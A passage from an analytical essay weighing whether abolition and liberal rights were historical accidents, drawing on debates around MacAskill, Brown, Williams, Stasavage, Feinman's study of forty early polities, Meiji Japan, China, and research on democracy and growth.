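Most of these accidents affected the date of abolition more than its eventual chances. From 1787 to 1838 British politics always had an antislavery lobby ready to use any favourable moment. Brown therefore thinks chance mattered mainly in the birth of the movement, and that legislation became far more likely once the movement existed. But the historian Michael Taylor argues that emancipation might still have stalled altogether if Parliament had not acted by 1838, because two leading campaigners, William Wilberforce and Zachary Macaulay, had died by then. In 1824 another leader, Fowell Buxton, would reportedly have been satisfied with abolition within seventy years.

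Even the start of the movement may have depended less on individuals than MacAskill suggests. Brown thinks Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, though a different one, if Clarkson had died of smallpox at the age of six. He also accepts that Massachusetts might have outlawed slavery without a revolution, and that evangelical Christians, frustrated by planters who kept the gospel from their slaves, might have opened another route to abolition. The historian Matthew Wyman-McCarthy observes in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* that Brown stresses the contingency of the moment, while MacAskill stresses the contingency of the activists' choices. The evidence for the contingency Brown stresses is better, because several people could have replaced Clarkson more easily than another event could have replaced the American Revolution.

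Brown's verdict has varied. In *Moral Capital* he called the British movement a historical accident, and he told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century had been very unlikely. In the Asterisk interview, he said that today's consensus against slavery was not inevitable, but he did not call it unlikely.

### Profits and industry

Economic explanations make abolition look much less accidental. Eric Williams, a historian who became the first prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that profits from slavery helped pay for Britain's Industrial Revolution. He also argued that Britain gave up slavery when its sugar colonies declined and its manufacturers came to prefer free trade. If the second claim were right, any country in Britain's position would have had the same reason to abolish slavery.

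Seymour Drescher disputed the second claim in *Econocide* (1977), arguing that British slavery was at the height of its potential when Parliament banned the trade, and that a mobilised public forced the government to act against the country's economic interests. The economic historian Martin Daunton (2023) reports that British ships carried 832,047 enslaved people between 1751 and 1775, about 43% of the transatlantic total and the highest figure for any quarter-century. The revolt in Saint-Domingue then removed British planters' greatest competitor. Drescher describes how plantations expanded around the Caribbean to fill the gap, while Britain and Brazil remained the largest importers of Africans. When abolitionists began their final campaign against the trade in 1804, they knew that slavery still had great economic promise.

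Abolition was also expensive. By MacAskill's account, the end of slavery raised the price of sugar by about half, which cost the British public £21 million over seven years. Parliament paid slaveholders £20 million in compensation, equal to 40% of the Treasury's annual spending. Between 1807 and 1867, enforcing the ban on the slave trade cost Britain almost 2% of its national income each year. Naval enforcement is the strongest evidence that slavery was not ending on its own, since a dying trade would not have needed sixty years of policing. The compensation is weaker evidence, because owners of a failing business would also have wanted a payout.

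Brown adds that he knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it had stopped paying. But Williams's argument requires only that Parliament lose interest in protecting planters, not that planters give up slavery themselves. Brown agrees that the share of the elite committed to slavery was shrinking by the 1820s. According to Wyman-McCarthy, research in the 1970s disproved the claim that the colonies had become unprofitable, while Williams's claim about free-market ideology proved more durable.

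Industry might have weakened slavery without making it unprofitable. The antislavery movement grew up in Britain during the Industrial Revolution, which suggests that the two were connected. *Does Decline Make Sense?* (2003) summarises a view common among recent historians, that industrialisation changed British production, trade and politics in ways that helped reform movements grow. In one version of this view, the historian David Brion Davis argued that condemning slavery overseas helped make wage labour at home look free and legitimate, which suited employers even if the abolitionists were sincere. Sinha, in *The Problem of Abolition in the Age of Capitalism*, calls Davis's book indisputably influential, though Davis himself acknowledged that it was controversial.

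Brown finds a version about the middle classes more promising. As politics opened up, it drew in people who were rich enough to take part but not rich enough to own slaves, and many of them resented the slaveholders' wealth and power. He thinks this is too crude to be a complete explanation, but he also says historians have not settled how industry and abolition were connected.

MacAskill offers the Netherlands as a counterexample. It was arguably the first modern economy, yet Dutch petitions against slavery attracted almost no signatures. This is good evidence that commerce and wealth were not enough to produce abolitionism, but it does little to undermine an industrial explanation. As Brown points out, the Dutch profited from slavery without industrialising as Britain did. We would therefore expect a weak Dutch movement if antislavery was linked to industry.

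Another economic argument is that machines would eventually have made slaves useless. But mechanisation came late to some of the main slave crops, and machine harvesting became widespread in the American South only after the Second World War. Slaves also did many jobs that early machines could not, working as clerks, craftsmen, soldiers and domestic servants, and owners sexually exploited many of them. Brown thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century. The economic evidence therefore does not explain the laws of 1807 and 1833, though industrial society may still have made antislavery politics more likely.

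### Revolt and war

Slaves had fought and fled their owners throughout history, but the revolt that began in Saint-Domingue in 1791 was the first to achieve lasting success on a large scale. The rebels overthrew the richest slave colony in the Americas. An essay on the history website Bunk argues, as Williams did, that this revolution did more than the American one to bring about the end of slavery. It also criticizes many historians for still ignoring his evidence.

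Haiti is a difficult case for Brown's claim that no country abolished slavery without Britain's example or force. Its enslaved people freed themselves before Britain had banned even the slave trade. If revolt and parliamentary campaigning could each end slavery, eventual abolition was more likely than if only one could. But the Haitian revolt is not fully independent evidence, because it depended on the turmoil of the French Revolution.

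The Haitian Revolution had mixed effects elsewhere. It frightened the British Parliament and encouraged planters in other colonies to expand, and Cuba soon became the fourth-largest importer of slaves in the Atlantic trade. The Jamaican rebellion of 1831–32 instead helped the case for emancipation in London, probably in part because Britain by then had a large, organised movement that could use the news to argue for it. Resistance by slaves was common in many periods, so it cannot by itself explain why slavery fell when it did.

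Abolition also depended on war. Britain could press other states to end the slave trade because it emerged from the Napoleonic Wars as the strongest naval power. If Napoleon had won, the leading power of the century would have been France, which had just restored slavery in its colonies. In the United States, abolition required a civil war. The historian Sean Wilentz criticizes most accounts of American slavery for making its end in 1865 seem inevitable. Campaigners mattered as well as armies. A review in The New York Review of Books reports that many historians now think the Civil War would not have happened without a strong abolitionist movement in Britain and America.

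Several critics say that MacAskill leaves out most of this. The philosopher Eric Schliesser, in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022), accuses him of crediting "moral entrepreneurs" with changes that also required revolution, war and payments to slaveholders. MacAskill gives much attention to Benjamin Lay, an eccentric Quaker who staged dramatic protests against slaveholders in the early eighteenth century, but according to Schliesser he never mentions Abraham Lincoln or Toussaint Louverture, who led the revolution in Saint-Domingue. *What We Owe the Past*, an essay in the journal Logos, makes a similar complaint about capitalism. It points out that Lay rejected the values of the marketplace along with slavery. It also points out that MacAskill cites the historian Robin Blackburn against Williams, although Blackburn considered his findings consistent with a strong version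 of Williams's thesis.

MacAskill has a partial reply. He wrote that a full account would have to cover the countless acts of resistance by slaves, but that he had chosen to examine what was hardest to explain, which was why people who benefited from slavery also opposed it. The complaint about Blackburn may also conflate Williams's two claims, since the book in question is mainly about how slavery contributed to economic growth. A historian can accept that slavery helped to finance industry and still deny that falling profits ended it.

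The critics' alternative explanations do not make abolition look inevitable, because revolutions and wars depend on chance at least as much as petitions do. They do more to weaken the lesson MacAskill draws for the present, that a few committed people can redirect history by changing what people value. If abolition also needed armies, rebellions and a change of government, campaigners today should expect to need more than good arguments.

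### Other liberal rights

The historian David Eltis argues that once north-western Europeans accepted equal individual rights, consistency pushed them towards opposing slavery. This resembles Hunt's view that declared rights have an inner logic. If Eltis is right, abolition was likely once liberal ideas had taken hold, and the remaining question is whether those ideas were themselves contingent. Sinha replies that Enlightenment thought also contained justifications for slavery. MacAskill adds that societies can live with inconsistency for a very long time. For example, the amendment that abolished slavery in the United States still allows forced labour as punishment for a crime.

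In his review *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, Michael Plant (2023) uses other movements to argue that contingency is usually short-lived. Many people had similar ideas about women's rights, gay rights and animal rights at around the same time. Plant expects that if Peter Singer had not written *Animal Liberation* in 1975, someone else would soon have made the same case. He concludes that individual campaigners probably change the date of a reform by decades.

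But these movements may not be independent of abolition. Brown says that the nineteenth-century women's rights movement grew directly out of the campaign against slavery, and that the American civil rights movement later made the gay rights movement more likely. Several movements with similar ideas could then all have resulted from one lucky event. Brown still expects that some movement for women's equality would have arisen anyway. The rapid spread of women's suffrage across very different countries also points to causes beyond the example of abolition.

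Religious toleration is more likely than abolition to have arisen independently more than once. Ashoka and Akbar adopted it more than eighteen centuries apart, and neither needed the European Enlightenment. But people less often invented laws that could bind the next ruler. Free speech has a separate history, since England stopped licensing books almost a century before the campaign against the slave trade began.

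Abolition is probably an extreme case among liberal rights. Enslaved people in the colonies had no votes and lived thousands of miles from Parliament, so reform in London required outsiders to take up their cause. Religious minorities, printers and property owners could often press for their own rights, and some had money or political allies. Chance should matter less where many people have both a strong interest in a right and some power to demand it. Abolition therefore supports the view that rights for powerless people are contingent, but it is weaker evidence about liberal rights as a whole.

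### Evidence that could settle the question

The best evidence that abolition was inevitable would be several societies that abolished slavery at similar stages of development despite having little contact with one another. Agreement between societies is not enough, because some may have adopted the view under the influence of others. MacAskill notes that monogamy spread across much of the world partly because powerful European states exported it, and antislavery spread in a similar way. Haiti and the northern American states, some of which acted against slavery before Britain did, come closest to being separate cases. But they were influenced by the same revolutionary era, and the American states also shared the British movement's Quaker roots.

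A second kind of evidence is timing. If slavery ended wherever a measurable condition changed, such as its profitability or the share of people working in industry, that condition probably helped cause abolition. Falling profits fail this test in Britain. Industrialisation fits the British case better, but that is only one case, and Britain put pressure on most of the countries that abolished slavery later, so their timing is weaker evidence.

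Even without the campaign that succeeded, abolition might have come by at least three other routes, through evangelical religion, action by the northern colonies, or revolt. A reform with several possible routes is more secure than one that depends on a single vote or leader. Eventual abolition was therefore more plausible than Brown's phrase "historical accident" suggests, though nobody knows how likely any of these routes was to succeed alone.

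Finally, a reform that outlasts its original supporters probably has deeper causes than their efforts. Slavery has remained illegal for generations since Britain lost its naval supremacy, and Brown says that no one today argues for restoring it. This is evidence that abolition is not fragile, but weaker evidence that it was not contingent, because a norm that began by accident can become stable once everyone has accepted it.

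### Eventually and in time

Much of the disagreement between MacAskill and Plant comes from mixing up whether a reform would have happened eventually with whether it would have happened before some particular technology.

How likely abolition was can depend heavily on the time span considered. Suppose that a slaveholding world has a 20% chance in each century of producing a successful antislavery movement, independently of the other centuries. The chance of abolition is then 20% within the first hundred years and 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, within a thousand. Someone who cares about the whole thousand years could fairly call abolition likely, but someone who expects a decisive invention within a century should call it unlikely.

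Plant supposes, generously, that the early abolitionists ended slavery 300 years sooner than it otherwise would have ended. He calls this a magnificent achievement but a disappointing one for MacAskill, who wants to show that people can influence the world a million years from now. This is a strong objection to MacAskill's claim, but a 300-year delay would have moved emancipation in the British Empire from 1833 to 2133. Even a delay of a century would have moved American emancipation from 1865 to 1965, twenty years after the first atomic bombs.

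MacAskill illustrates the danger with ancient Rome. He imagines that the Romans, who enslaved people and watched men kill one another for entertainment, were about to develop AGI under an emperor such as Nero or Caligula. The Romans might have given up slavery after another thousand years of reflection, but the technology could have allowed their rulers to make their own values permanent before then.

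This argument assumes that technology could have advanced as fast as it did without the reform. If industrial growth produces both antislavery movements and powerful inventions, whatever delays one will probably delay the other, and reform may still arrive in time. MacAskill thinks that liberal culture helped technological progress but was not necessary for it. He guesses that without it, China and other countries would have reached today's level of technology anyway, perhaps somewhat later. This guess conflicts with the claim that free societies outcompete the rest. If freedom is a large advantage in developing technology, an unfree world would probably take much longer to invent anything so powerful, and reformers would have more time.

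## The case that shared government is old and widespread

The political scientist David Stasavage thinks autocracy was only one of two common forms of government, whereas Garfinkel's forecast treated dictatorship as the normal condition of states. Stasavage argues that rulers all over the world often had to govern with a council or assembly, and that many did so without any influence from ancient Greece. If he is right, sharing power is old and common. That wouldn't show that liberal rights are too, because the members of a council can restrain a king and still own slaves.

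### Early democracy

In *The Decline and Rise of Democracy*, Stasavage (2020) uses "early democracy" for a system in which a ruler governed jointly with a council or assembly whose members did not depend on the ruler's favour. These members supplied information, helped with administration and could refuse consent. In some places the council chose the ruler, while in others the position was mainly hereditary. Councils ranged from small gatherings of the elite to bodies that involved much of the community.

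People who had a voice in an early democracy used it often. They could give their representatives binding instructions, and localities could frequently reject central decisions. Modern democracies let nearly every adult vote, but only every few years, and elected representatives may then decide as they like.

European invaders found early democracies that shared power more widely than their own governments did. French Jesuits among the Huron, a farming people in what is now Ontario, described local and central councils in which many people, including women, took part. In 1636 one missionary compared the central council to the Estates General of France, which had not met for over twenty years and would not meet again until 1789. When Hernán Cortés entered Tlaxcala in Mexico in 1519, he found no supreme ruler and thought its government "almost like that of Venice, or Genoa, or Pisa".

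Stasavage argues that early democracy was most common in small societies, where people lived close enough to attend assemblies. Representation eased the problem of distance, but representatives still had to travel, and their constituents had to monitor them.

Rulers' ignorance also helped shared government develop. A ruler who doesn't know how much grain a district grows can easily set the tax too low and lose revenue, or set it so high that people revolt or leave. Local representatives know what the land produces, so the ruler has a reason to give them a share of power in return for their help.

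The third condition was bargaining strength. Rulers who needed soldiers or money but could not take them by force offered political rights in exchange. People who could move elsewhere had even more bargaining strength. In Arabia before Islam, for instance, nomads who disliked a leader's decisions could leave, and leaders governed through councils.

Ahmed and Stasavage (2020), in *Origins of Early Democracy*, tested the argument about information on the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, a set of 186 well-described societies that anthropologists compare. Where farmland varies a lot over short distances, a ruler will find it harder to guess the harvest, so councils should be more common. The historian Jack Visnjic reports that the data in Stasavage's book fit this prediction, but in *Rediscovering Democracy* (2020) he also points to exceptions. Many Greek democracies levied no direct taxes, so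 their assemblies can hardly have arisen to help collect them, and the late Roman Republic was large.

In *The Autocratic Challenge to Democracy*, a Law & Liberty reviewer asks why representatives would admit that their land was good if honesty meant a higher tax. The theory needs an answer, and a plausible one is that representatives lose less by telling the truth if they have some say over how the ruler spends the money. But then their honesty depends on having real power and not just a seat. The reviewer also doubts that easy exit favours councils at all. If people can leave an autocrat who taxes them too heavily, he has to moderate his demands anyway, and they may be content to let him rule.

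Both reviewers also think the category is too broad. Visnjic observes that it groups the Roman Republic with the Mesopotamian kingdom of Mari, although Rome had more in common with the modern United States. Law & Liberty's reviewer complains that under it, oligarchies count as democracies. Stasavage anticipated this complaint and argues that the two were hard to separate in practice. Among the Huron, only chiefs attended the central council, but each chief had to face another council in his home village. This argument fits the Huron, but it works less well for places where only the rich had any voice. "Early democracy" is therefore best read as a label for governments in which somebody could refuse the ruler, regardless of how many people could.

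### Why councils lost ground

Early democracy disappeared from many societies as they grew, as rulers learned to measure what people produced, and as people had nowhere left to move. Rulers could instead govern through a bureaucracy whose officials they chose and controlled. Writing let officials keep records and communicate over long distances. Geometry helped them survey fields, and knowledge of soils helped them set a different tax for each kind of land. Irrigation and other intensive farming made harvests easier for outsiders to assess. Stasavage calls it a paradox that the advance of civilisation made autocracy work better.

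Around 1300, the share of economic output that the kings of England and France collected in tax was roughly a tenth or less of what the Song emperors took in China in 1086 or the Abbasid caliphs took in Iraq in 850. Philip the Fair of France, whom historians often credit with centralising his kingdom, had a permanent central staff of a few dozen people and no standing army. He had to raise money by negotiating with one local group after another. European assemblies survived largely because kings were weak. By the time kings built strong bureaucracies, the assemblies were too well established to remove.

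In the Middle East, councils lost power quickly. When Muslim conquerors from Arabia took over Iraq in the seventh century, they found a working tax bureaucracy that its Sasanian rulers had only recently built. The caliphs kept the officials, so they no longer needed to consult councils. Stasavage notes that a century earlier the conquerors would have found no such bureaucracy, and democracy in the region might have developed very differently.

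Councils arose in so many unconnected places that some form of shared government was probably likely wherever the conditions for it held. Chance seems to have played a much larger part in which regions still had councils by 1700.

### The freedoms of Graeber and Wengrow

While Stasavage looks at institutions, the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow look at what people were able to do. In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), they propose three basic freedoms: to move away, to disobey orders, and to create new social arrangements or switch between different ones.

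People in much of North America could move far from home partly because they could expect to find members of their own clan there, who had a duty to take them in. Disobedience was normal among the Huron, whose chiefs could persuade people but could not force them. As an example of the third freedom, Graeber and Wengrow describe peoples of the Great Plains who gave some of their members police powers during the annual buffalo hunt and withdrew those powers when the season ended. They conclude that such people understood coercive authority and chose when to tolerate it. They ask how most of humanity later lost the ability to choose.

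Specialists admired the breadth of Graeber and Wengrow's book more than its argument. The ancient historian Walter Scheidel replied that much of the evidence fits the materialist accounts they reject. He accepted that people experimented, but argued that over thousands of years farming, denser populations and competition between states narrowed the range of arrangements that lasted. Ian Morris, an archaeologist and historian, objected that striking examples can prove a free society was possible, but only a systematic comparison could show how common such societies were.

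David Bell, the historian who had defended Hunt against Moyn, disputed another part of the book, in which Graeber and Wengrow trace some Enlightenment ideas of freedom to the Huron statesman Kondiaronk. Kondiaronk's criticisms of French society appeared in a dialogue that the Baron de Lahontan published in 1703. Bell thought Graeber and Wengrow had trusted the dialogue too much, since European authors of the time often attributed their own opinions to foreigners.

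Scheidel's objection matters most for the future. The freedom to leave depends on having somewhere to go, and states now claim almost all habitable land. If early freedom depended on open land and weak rulers, its long history gives little reason to expect freedom for people who have neither.

### Forty early governments compared

*The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time* (Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues, 2026) has since partly met Morris's demand for systematic comparison. It compares 40 cases from 31 polities (independent political units) in Europe, Asia and the Americas. Four of the polities appear at more than one date. Many of the 31 polities left few or no written records, so the researchers chose 27 proxies (observable signs of how a government worked) that archaeologists could look for in ruins as well as texts.

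The proxies fall under six questions. Four are about how concentrated power was: where leaders made decisions, who made them, whether institutions limited the ruler, and whether public art and inscriptions glorified a dynasty. The other two are about inclusion: how easily people could gather and take part, and how easily they could get information. Most proxies score 1 for a sign of autocracy and 0 for its absence, with 0.5 for some intermediate cases. For example, a palace more than five times the size of an average house scores 1, and so does a main plaza that ordinary people could not freely enter.

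The researchers averaged the proxies under each question and added the six averages to get an autocracy index from 0 to 6. If the evidence for one proxy was missing, they averaged the rest. Four of the six questions are about concentrated power and two are about inclusion, so concentrated power counts for twice as much.

According to ASU News' *Deep history of democracy*, the Maya city of Tikal scored towards the autocratic end, while Teotihuacan, a city of about 80,000 people in central Mexico, scored as more collective. In Scientific American's *What archaeology reveals about the rise of all-powerful rulers*, Gary Feinman, the archaeologist who led the study, says that temples at places like Tikal have room at the top for two or three people at most, while the pyramids of Teotihuacan have room for ten or twelve. He adds that Maya temples often served as kings' tombs, but archaeologists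 who tunnelled under Teotihuacan's three largest pyramids in search of a royal burial never found one. The city's murals show groups of unnamed figures, often in procession.

Feinman and colleagues then compared the index with other features of each society. They report the results as R-squared, the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line relationship with another accounts for. It ranges from 0 (no such relationship) to 1 (a perfect one).

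| Feature | Link with the autocracy index | R-squared | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time since farming began in the region | No clear link | 0.05 | 39 |
| Population | Larger polities slightly more autocratic | 0.11 | 40 |
| Levels in the political and ceremonial hierarchy | More levels, slightly more autocratic | 0.17 | 35 |
| Inequality in burials and valuable goods | More unequal, more autocratic | 0.37 | 40 |
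| Officials chosen by rules and ability | More merit, less autocratic | 0.53 | 31 |
| External revenue | More external revenue, more autocratic | 0.54 | 40 |
| Ritual as spectacle | More spectacle, more autocratic | 0.59 | 39 |

Population accounts for about 11% of the variation in autocracy, although Feinman put it at around a quarter in his interview. Europe, Asia and the Americas had similar average scores and spreads. Within ancient Mexico and Central America alone, scores covered almost the whole scale. Athens and republican Rome scored as relatively democratic, as did Teotihuacan, Tlaxcala, the Iroquois and the Indus Valley city of Mohenjo-daro.

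External revenue is income that a ruler can control without the general population's cooperation. The researchers scored it by looking for royal estates, slave or other forced labour, and the ruler's control of mines or long-distance trade. It accounts for about 54% of the variation. Feinman argues that a ruler who lives on small taxes from many farmers needs them to stay and pay, while a ruler with a mine needs only enough guards to hold it and can largely ignore everyone else. An earlier comparison of thirty premodern states by Richard Blanton and Lane Fargher found the same pattern, so it is less likely to be a quirk of one sample. In Penn State's *Q&A*, one of Feinman's co-authors extends the point to modern oil.

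The results do not fit well with parts of Stasavage's book, though he co-wrote the paper. He had argued that small scale favoured early democracy, but size matters little in this sample. He had also presented bureaucracy as the autocrat's substitute for a council, whereas here rule-bound officials are associated with shared power. The two views of bureaucracy can be partly reconciled, because a bureaucracy loyal to the ruler differs from one that follows its own rules. China is still a hard case, because Stasavage thinks its examination system made the elite part of the state, while Feinman thinks officials who had passed the examinations often restrained the emperor.

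### How far to trust the comparison

The 40 cases are the ones that Feinman and colleagues happened to know well. None is from Africa, where Stasavage found some of his examples of early democracy. The team acknowledges the gaps and plans to add more cases. Stasavage says in the Field Museum's *New study shows democracy has deep global roots* (2026) that both forms of government "were widespread in the ancient world". That is a fair summary of where they occurred, since the sample includes both in the same regions, but the sample can't yet show what proportion of early states had either form.

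The sample also contains fewer independent cases than its size suggests. Rome appears seven times, at different dates, and makes up more than a sixth of the sample. A society's government in one century depends partly on its government in the century before, so the statistical tests probably make the results look more certain than they are.

Buildings are uncertain evidence of political institutions. One proxy counts a rectangular decision-making space as a sign of autocracy and a round one as a sign of shared power. By that standard, the House of Commons, with its facing benches, would count as autocratic. Large plazas are also ambiguous, since a crowd can gather in one to debate or to applaud a king. Feinman points out that with so many proxies, a mistake about one hardly changes the total. This is a good answer if the mistakes are random, but a weaker one if many of the proxies share the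 same mistaken assumption about what large open spaces were for.

The same experts who scored a society's government also scored its revenue. Feinman thinks most of Teotihuacan's revenue came from taxes on labour and perhaps on farmers and craftspeople, but the city left no written accounts. An archaeologist who expects shared government to go with internal taxes could easily interpret ambiguous remains to fit that expectation.

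Some of the correlation may be built into the definitions. A society without a royal family cannot have royal estates, and not having a royal family usually also lowers its autocracy score. The problem is worse for ritual, because two of its three proxies record whether the ruler was the central figure and whether he claimed to be a god. That may be why ritual has the highest R-squared in the table, even though Feinman and colleagues describe revenue as the strongest indicator.

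Finally, a correlation between external revenue and autocracy does not establish which came first. Julius Caesar's conquest of Gaul brought him wealth that helped him challenge the Roman Republic, so in that case the revenue came first. But Feinman also describes cases where autocracy came first, and autocrats then captured the labour of free farmers so that they no longer had to bargain with them for taxes. Feinman's *Vicious Cycles* (2026) treats revenue, concentrated power and inequality as reinforcing one another, and he warns against concluding that economics mechanically determines politics. Athens, for example, drew large sums from silver mines worked by slaves, and for a time from the tribute of weaker cities, yet its citizens shared power more widely than almost anyone else in the ancient world.

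### Collective rule and individual rights

None of the 27 proxies concerns the treatment of slaves, the position of women or the legal rights of the accused. Slavery appears in the study only as a source of revenue. A society could therefore get a very low autocracy score while most of the people in it had no rights.

Athens came close to this. Any adult male citizen could speak and vote in the assembly, and ordinary men served by lot on the council and on juries. Women, slaves and resident foreigners, who together made up most of the adult population, were excluded. The law forbade enslaving citizens for debt and generally forbade torturing them, but the courts normally accepted a slave's evidence only if it had been extracted by torture.

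Citizens had less protection from one another. The Athenians could vote to banish a man for ten years without accusing him of anything, and in 399 BC a jury sentenced Socrates to death, partly for failing to honour the city's gods. In 1819 the French writer Benjamin Constant argued that the ancients thought of liberty as a share in collective power and accepted that the community could control the individual almost completely. Moderns, he said, want a private life that the community leaves alone. In *Demopolis*, a study that combines political theory with ancient history, Ober calls self-government of the Athenian kind "democracy before liberalism".

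The Huron are evidence against the view that individual freedom began in Europe. Their chiefs could not compel obedience, so an ordinary Huron was freer from command than a French peasant. Women had a voice in councils and could leave their husbands. If someone committed murder, the killer's relatives and neighbours owed gifts to the victim's family, which gave everyone a reason to restrain violent kin. These customs protected much of what liberal rights protect, without a state.

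But this protection came from belonging to a family and a people. The Huron adopted some of the enemies they captured and tortured others to death, sometimes over many hours. Someone who killed a suspected witch also ran little risk of punishment. In the tunnels at Teotihuacan, archaeologists found victims of human sacrifice, though no king. Nobody knows how the city's people chose the victims, but sharing power among many officials evidently did not guarantee everyone's life there.

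Colonial America shows most clearly that shared government and slavery can have the same cause, in this case a shortage of labour. Stasavage explains that land there was plentiful and labour scarce, so British settlers could demand political rights by threatening to move elsewhere or not to come at all, and white men gained the vote. Virginia held its first assembly in 1619, the same year that Africans began arriving in the colony. They could not refuse to come or choose to leave. The labour shortage gave planters a strong motive to force them to work, and Africans who escaped could not easily blend into the free population.

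Sharing power can also make oppression more popular. Law & Liberty's reviewer faults Stasavage for neglecting majorities that persecute minorities, citing racial segregation in the American South, which white majorities wanted. The example is imperfect because southern states also stopped most black citizens from voting. In Mississippi and South Carolina, where black people outnumbered white people around 1900, segregation required excluding the majority from voting. The general point is still sound, because people who can vote also need enough allies for their votes to protect them.

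Councils have nevertheless helped to create some rights. In 1215, English barons forced King John to accept Magna Carta, which promised that no free man would be imprisoned except by the lawful judgment of his equals or the law of the land. This is recognisably a liberal right, and it came from the kind of bargaining Stasavage describes. But bargaining tends to produce rights for those who take part in it, and this right did not cover serfs, who made up a large share of the peasants.

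### What remains of the exception claim

The weakest part of the exception claim is the idea that unchecked rule is humanity's normal condition. Garfinkel acknowledged small states with assemblies but saw them as occasional and short-lived. Stasavage's evidence suggests that they were common and that several lasted a long time. Monte Albán in southern Mexico shared power for more than a thousand years, far longer than any modern democracy, before statues of hereditary rulers appeared and the city collapsed. Shared government is also much harder than abolition to dismiss as a lucky accident, because it has many separate origins, while abolition spread in nearly a single wave.

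How common early democracy was depends on whether one counts societies or people. The Huron numbered a few tens of thousands. Two thousand years ago, the Roman and Han Chinese empires, both ruled by emperors, together probably contained about two-fifths of humanity. Most societies could therefore have been early democracies at a time when most people lived under autocrats. Counting societies is more useful for judging whether human beings can share power, and counting people for judging the conditions a typical person has lived in.

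The claim that liberal rights are a historical exception still holds for the full set of rights, which is recent and, over the whole of history, rare. Neither Stasavage nor Feinman and colleagues describe an early society that gave legal protection to nearly everyone, including women, outsiders and the poor. Some groups, such as Athenian citizens and Huron women, had some of these rights but not all of them.

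Stasavage does see one advantage in modern democracy. Because it promises broad participation, the people it leaves out have a powerful argument for being included, and African Americans eventually used that argument to win the vote. They could not count on the same voting rights as everyone else until about 350 years after the first Virginia assembly.

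## The case that liberal institutions win and adapt

Laws that protect nearly everyone are recent, even though councils are ancient. One explanation is that liberal rights are most useful in a modern economy. A country of factories, banks and laboratories can gain a great deal from a free press or a commercial court, while a village of farmers gains little. On this view, liberal rights are recent because modern economies are recent, and they spread because states that adopted them grew richer and stronger than states that didn't.

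If so, liberal rights are much less contingent than the history of abolition suggests. Sooner or later some state would have tried them, and its rivals would have had to adopt them too. The rights should also withstand ordinary pressures, though perhaps only while states benefit from granting them.

### Institutional selection

Institutional selection is the spread of institutions because they make states more productive or better at war. It works a little like natural selection. States have different institutions, and states without the advantageous ones either copy their rivals or lose ground.

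Several liberal institutions could give a state this kind of advantage. Free workers can move to the jobs where they produce most, and they have a reason to learn new skills because they keep the higher wages. Open inquiry exposes mistakes and lets inventors build on one another's work. Impersonal law, which treats strangers and the ruler's friends alike, makes it safer to lend money or build a factory. The state can then use the extra output to pay for ships and guns.

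Liberal institutions benefit the state as a whole, so people who would lose from a reform may resist it. Caribbean slavery was profitable when Britain banned the slave trade, and planters had no reason to welcome a change that might make the empire more productive a generation later. Selection for liberal institutions often depends on a foreign threat that frightens such groups, or a government strong enough to overrule them.

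Imitation can also spread an institution that does nothing useful. Marginal Revolution's *Is Democracy Doomed?* (2019) points out that the richest and most powerful countries were usually democracies, so modernity looked like "a package deal", even though most research had found little evidence that democracy caused growth. People who admired American wealth may have wanted American elections too. The spread of democracy is therefore poor evidence that it works, and it could reverse if the most admired country were an autocracy.

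### Japan and China

Japan is the classic case of a state that reformed because it feared its rivals. American warships arrived in 1853, and Western powers soon imposed treaties that exempted their citizens from Japanese courts. The Meiji government, which took power in 1868, set out to learn what made the West strong. Within a decade it had abolished the feudal domains, ended samurai privileges, let commoners choose their occupations and sell land, and introduced compulsory schooling and conscription. It also wrote Western-style legal codes, partly because the Western powers would not give up their own courts in Japan until it did. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905.

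These reforms greatly increased ordinary people's freedom, and few of the men behind them were liberals. But the reformers were selective. The constitution of 1889 allowed free speech only "within the limits of law", and about 1% of the population could vote in the first election. All men gained the vote in 1925, the same year that the government made it a crime to campaign against the imperial system or private property. By the late 1930s the army dominated politics. Japan became a liberal democracy only after losing a war, under a constitution that American occupation officials drafted. Competition explains Japan's free labour and legal codes well, but it explains less of the country's political freedom than conquest does.

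China today is a harder case. Since 1978 the Communist Party has allowed private business, welcomed foreign investment and built up commercial law, while keeping its monopoly on power and censoring its critics. In *How China achieved innovation without freedom*, the political scientist Jennifer Lind (2025) argues that China has already reached the technological frontier. Many Western observers had expected censorship to stop it from inventing much of its own. China ranks tenth in the Global Innovation Index, ahead of Japan, Germany and France, and Lind notes that one Chinese company, DJI, has more than 70% of the world market for commercial drones.

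Lind calls the Chinese model "smart authoritarianism", which means accepting some lost growth in return for the regime's survival. In 2020 the government began a crackdown on technology companies. It destroyed a huge amount of wealth, but Lind says the government has eased up considerably since 2023. An autocracy can therefore correct some expensive mistakes without an election.

Defenders of institutional selection can reply that China grew by adopting the economic parts of liberalism, that its income per person is still only about a sixth of America's, and that it may yet have to liberalise or stall. That is possible, but the prediction can't be proved wrong unless it has a deadline. Japan and China both suggest that rulers can adopt some liberal institutions without the others. Rulers have strong reasons to adopt free labour and commercial law, which enrich the state, and much weaker reasons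 to adopt free speech and fair elections, which limit their own power.

### Growth after democratisation

If liberal institutions spread because they work, countries should do better after adopting them. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019) studied 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, a period with 122 transitions to democracy and 71 reversals. Economies tend to shrink just before a country democratises, which can distort a simple before-and-after comparison. In their main analysis, they therefore compared countries with similar income paths over the previous four years and adjusted for lasting differences between them.

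A second method modelled how likely each country was to democratise, given its recent income. A third relied on regional waves of democratisation, since a wave among a country's neighbours is less likely to result from that country's own economic prospects. All three methods suggested that democracy raises GDP per person by about 20 to 25% over about 25 years.

Most of that gain builds up after the first year. In the main model, democracy raises GDP per person by 0.787% in the first year, and about 96.3% of any gain carries over to the next year. If democracy lasts, the total approaches 0.787/(1 − 0.963), or about 21%. This total is very sensitive to small changes in the carry-over rate.

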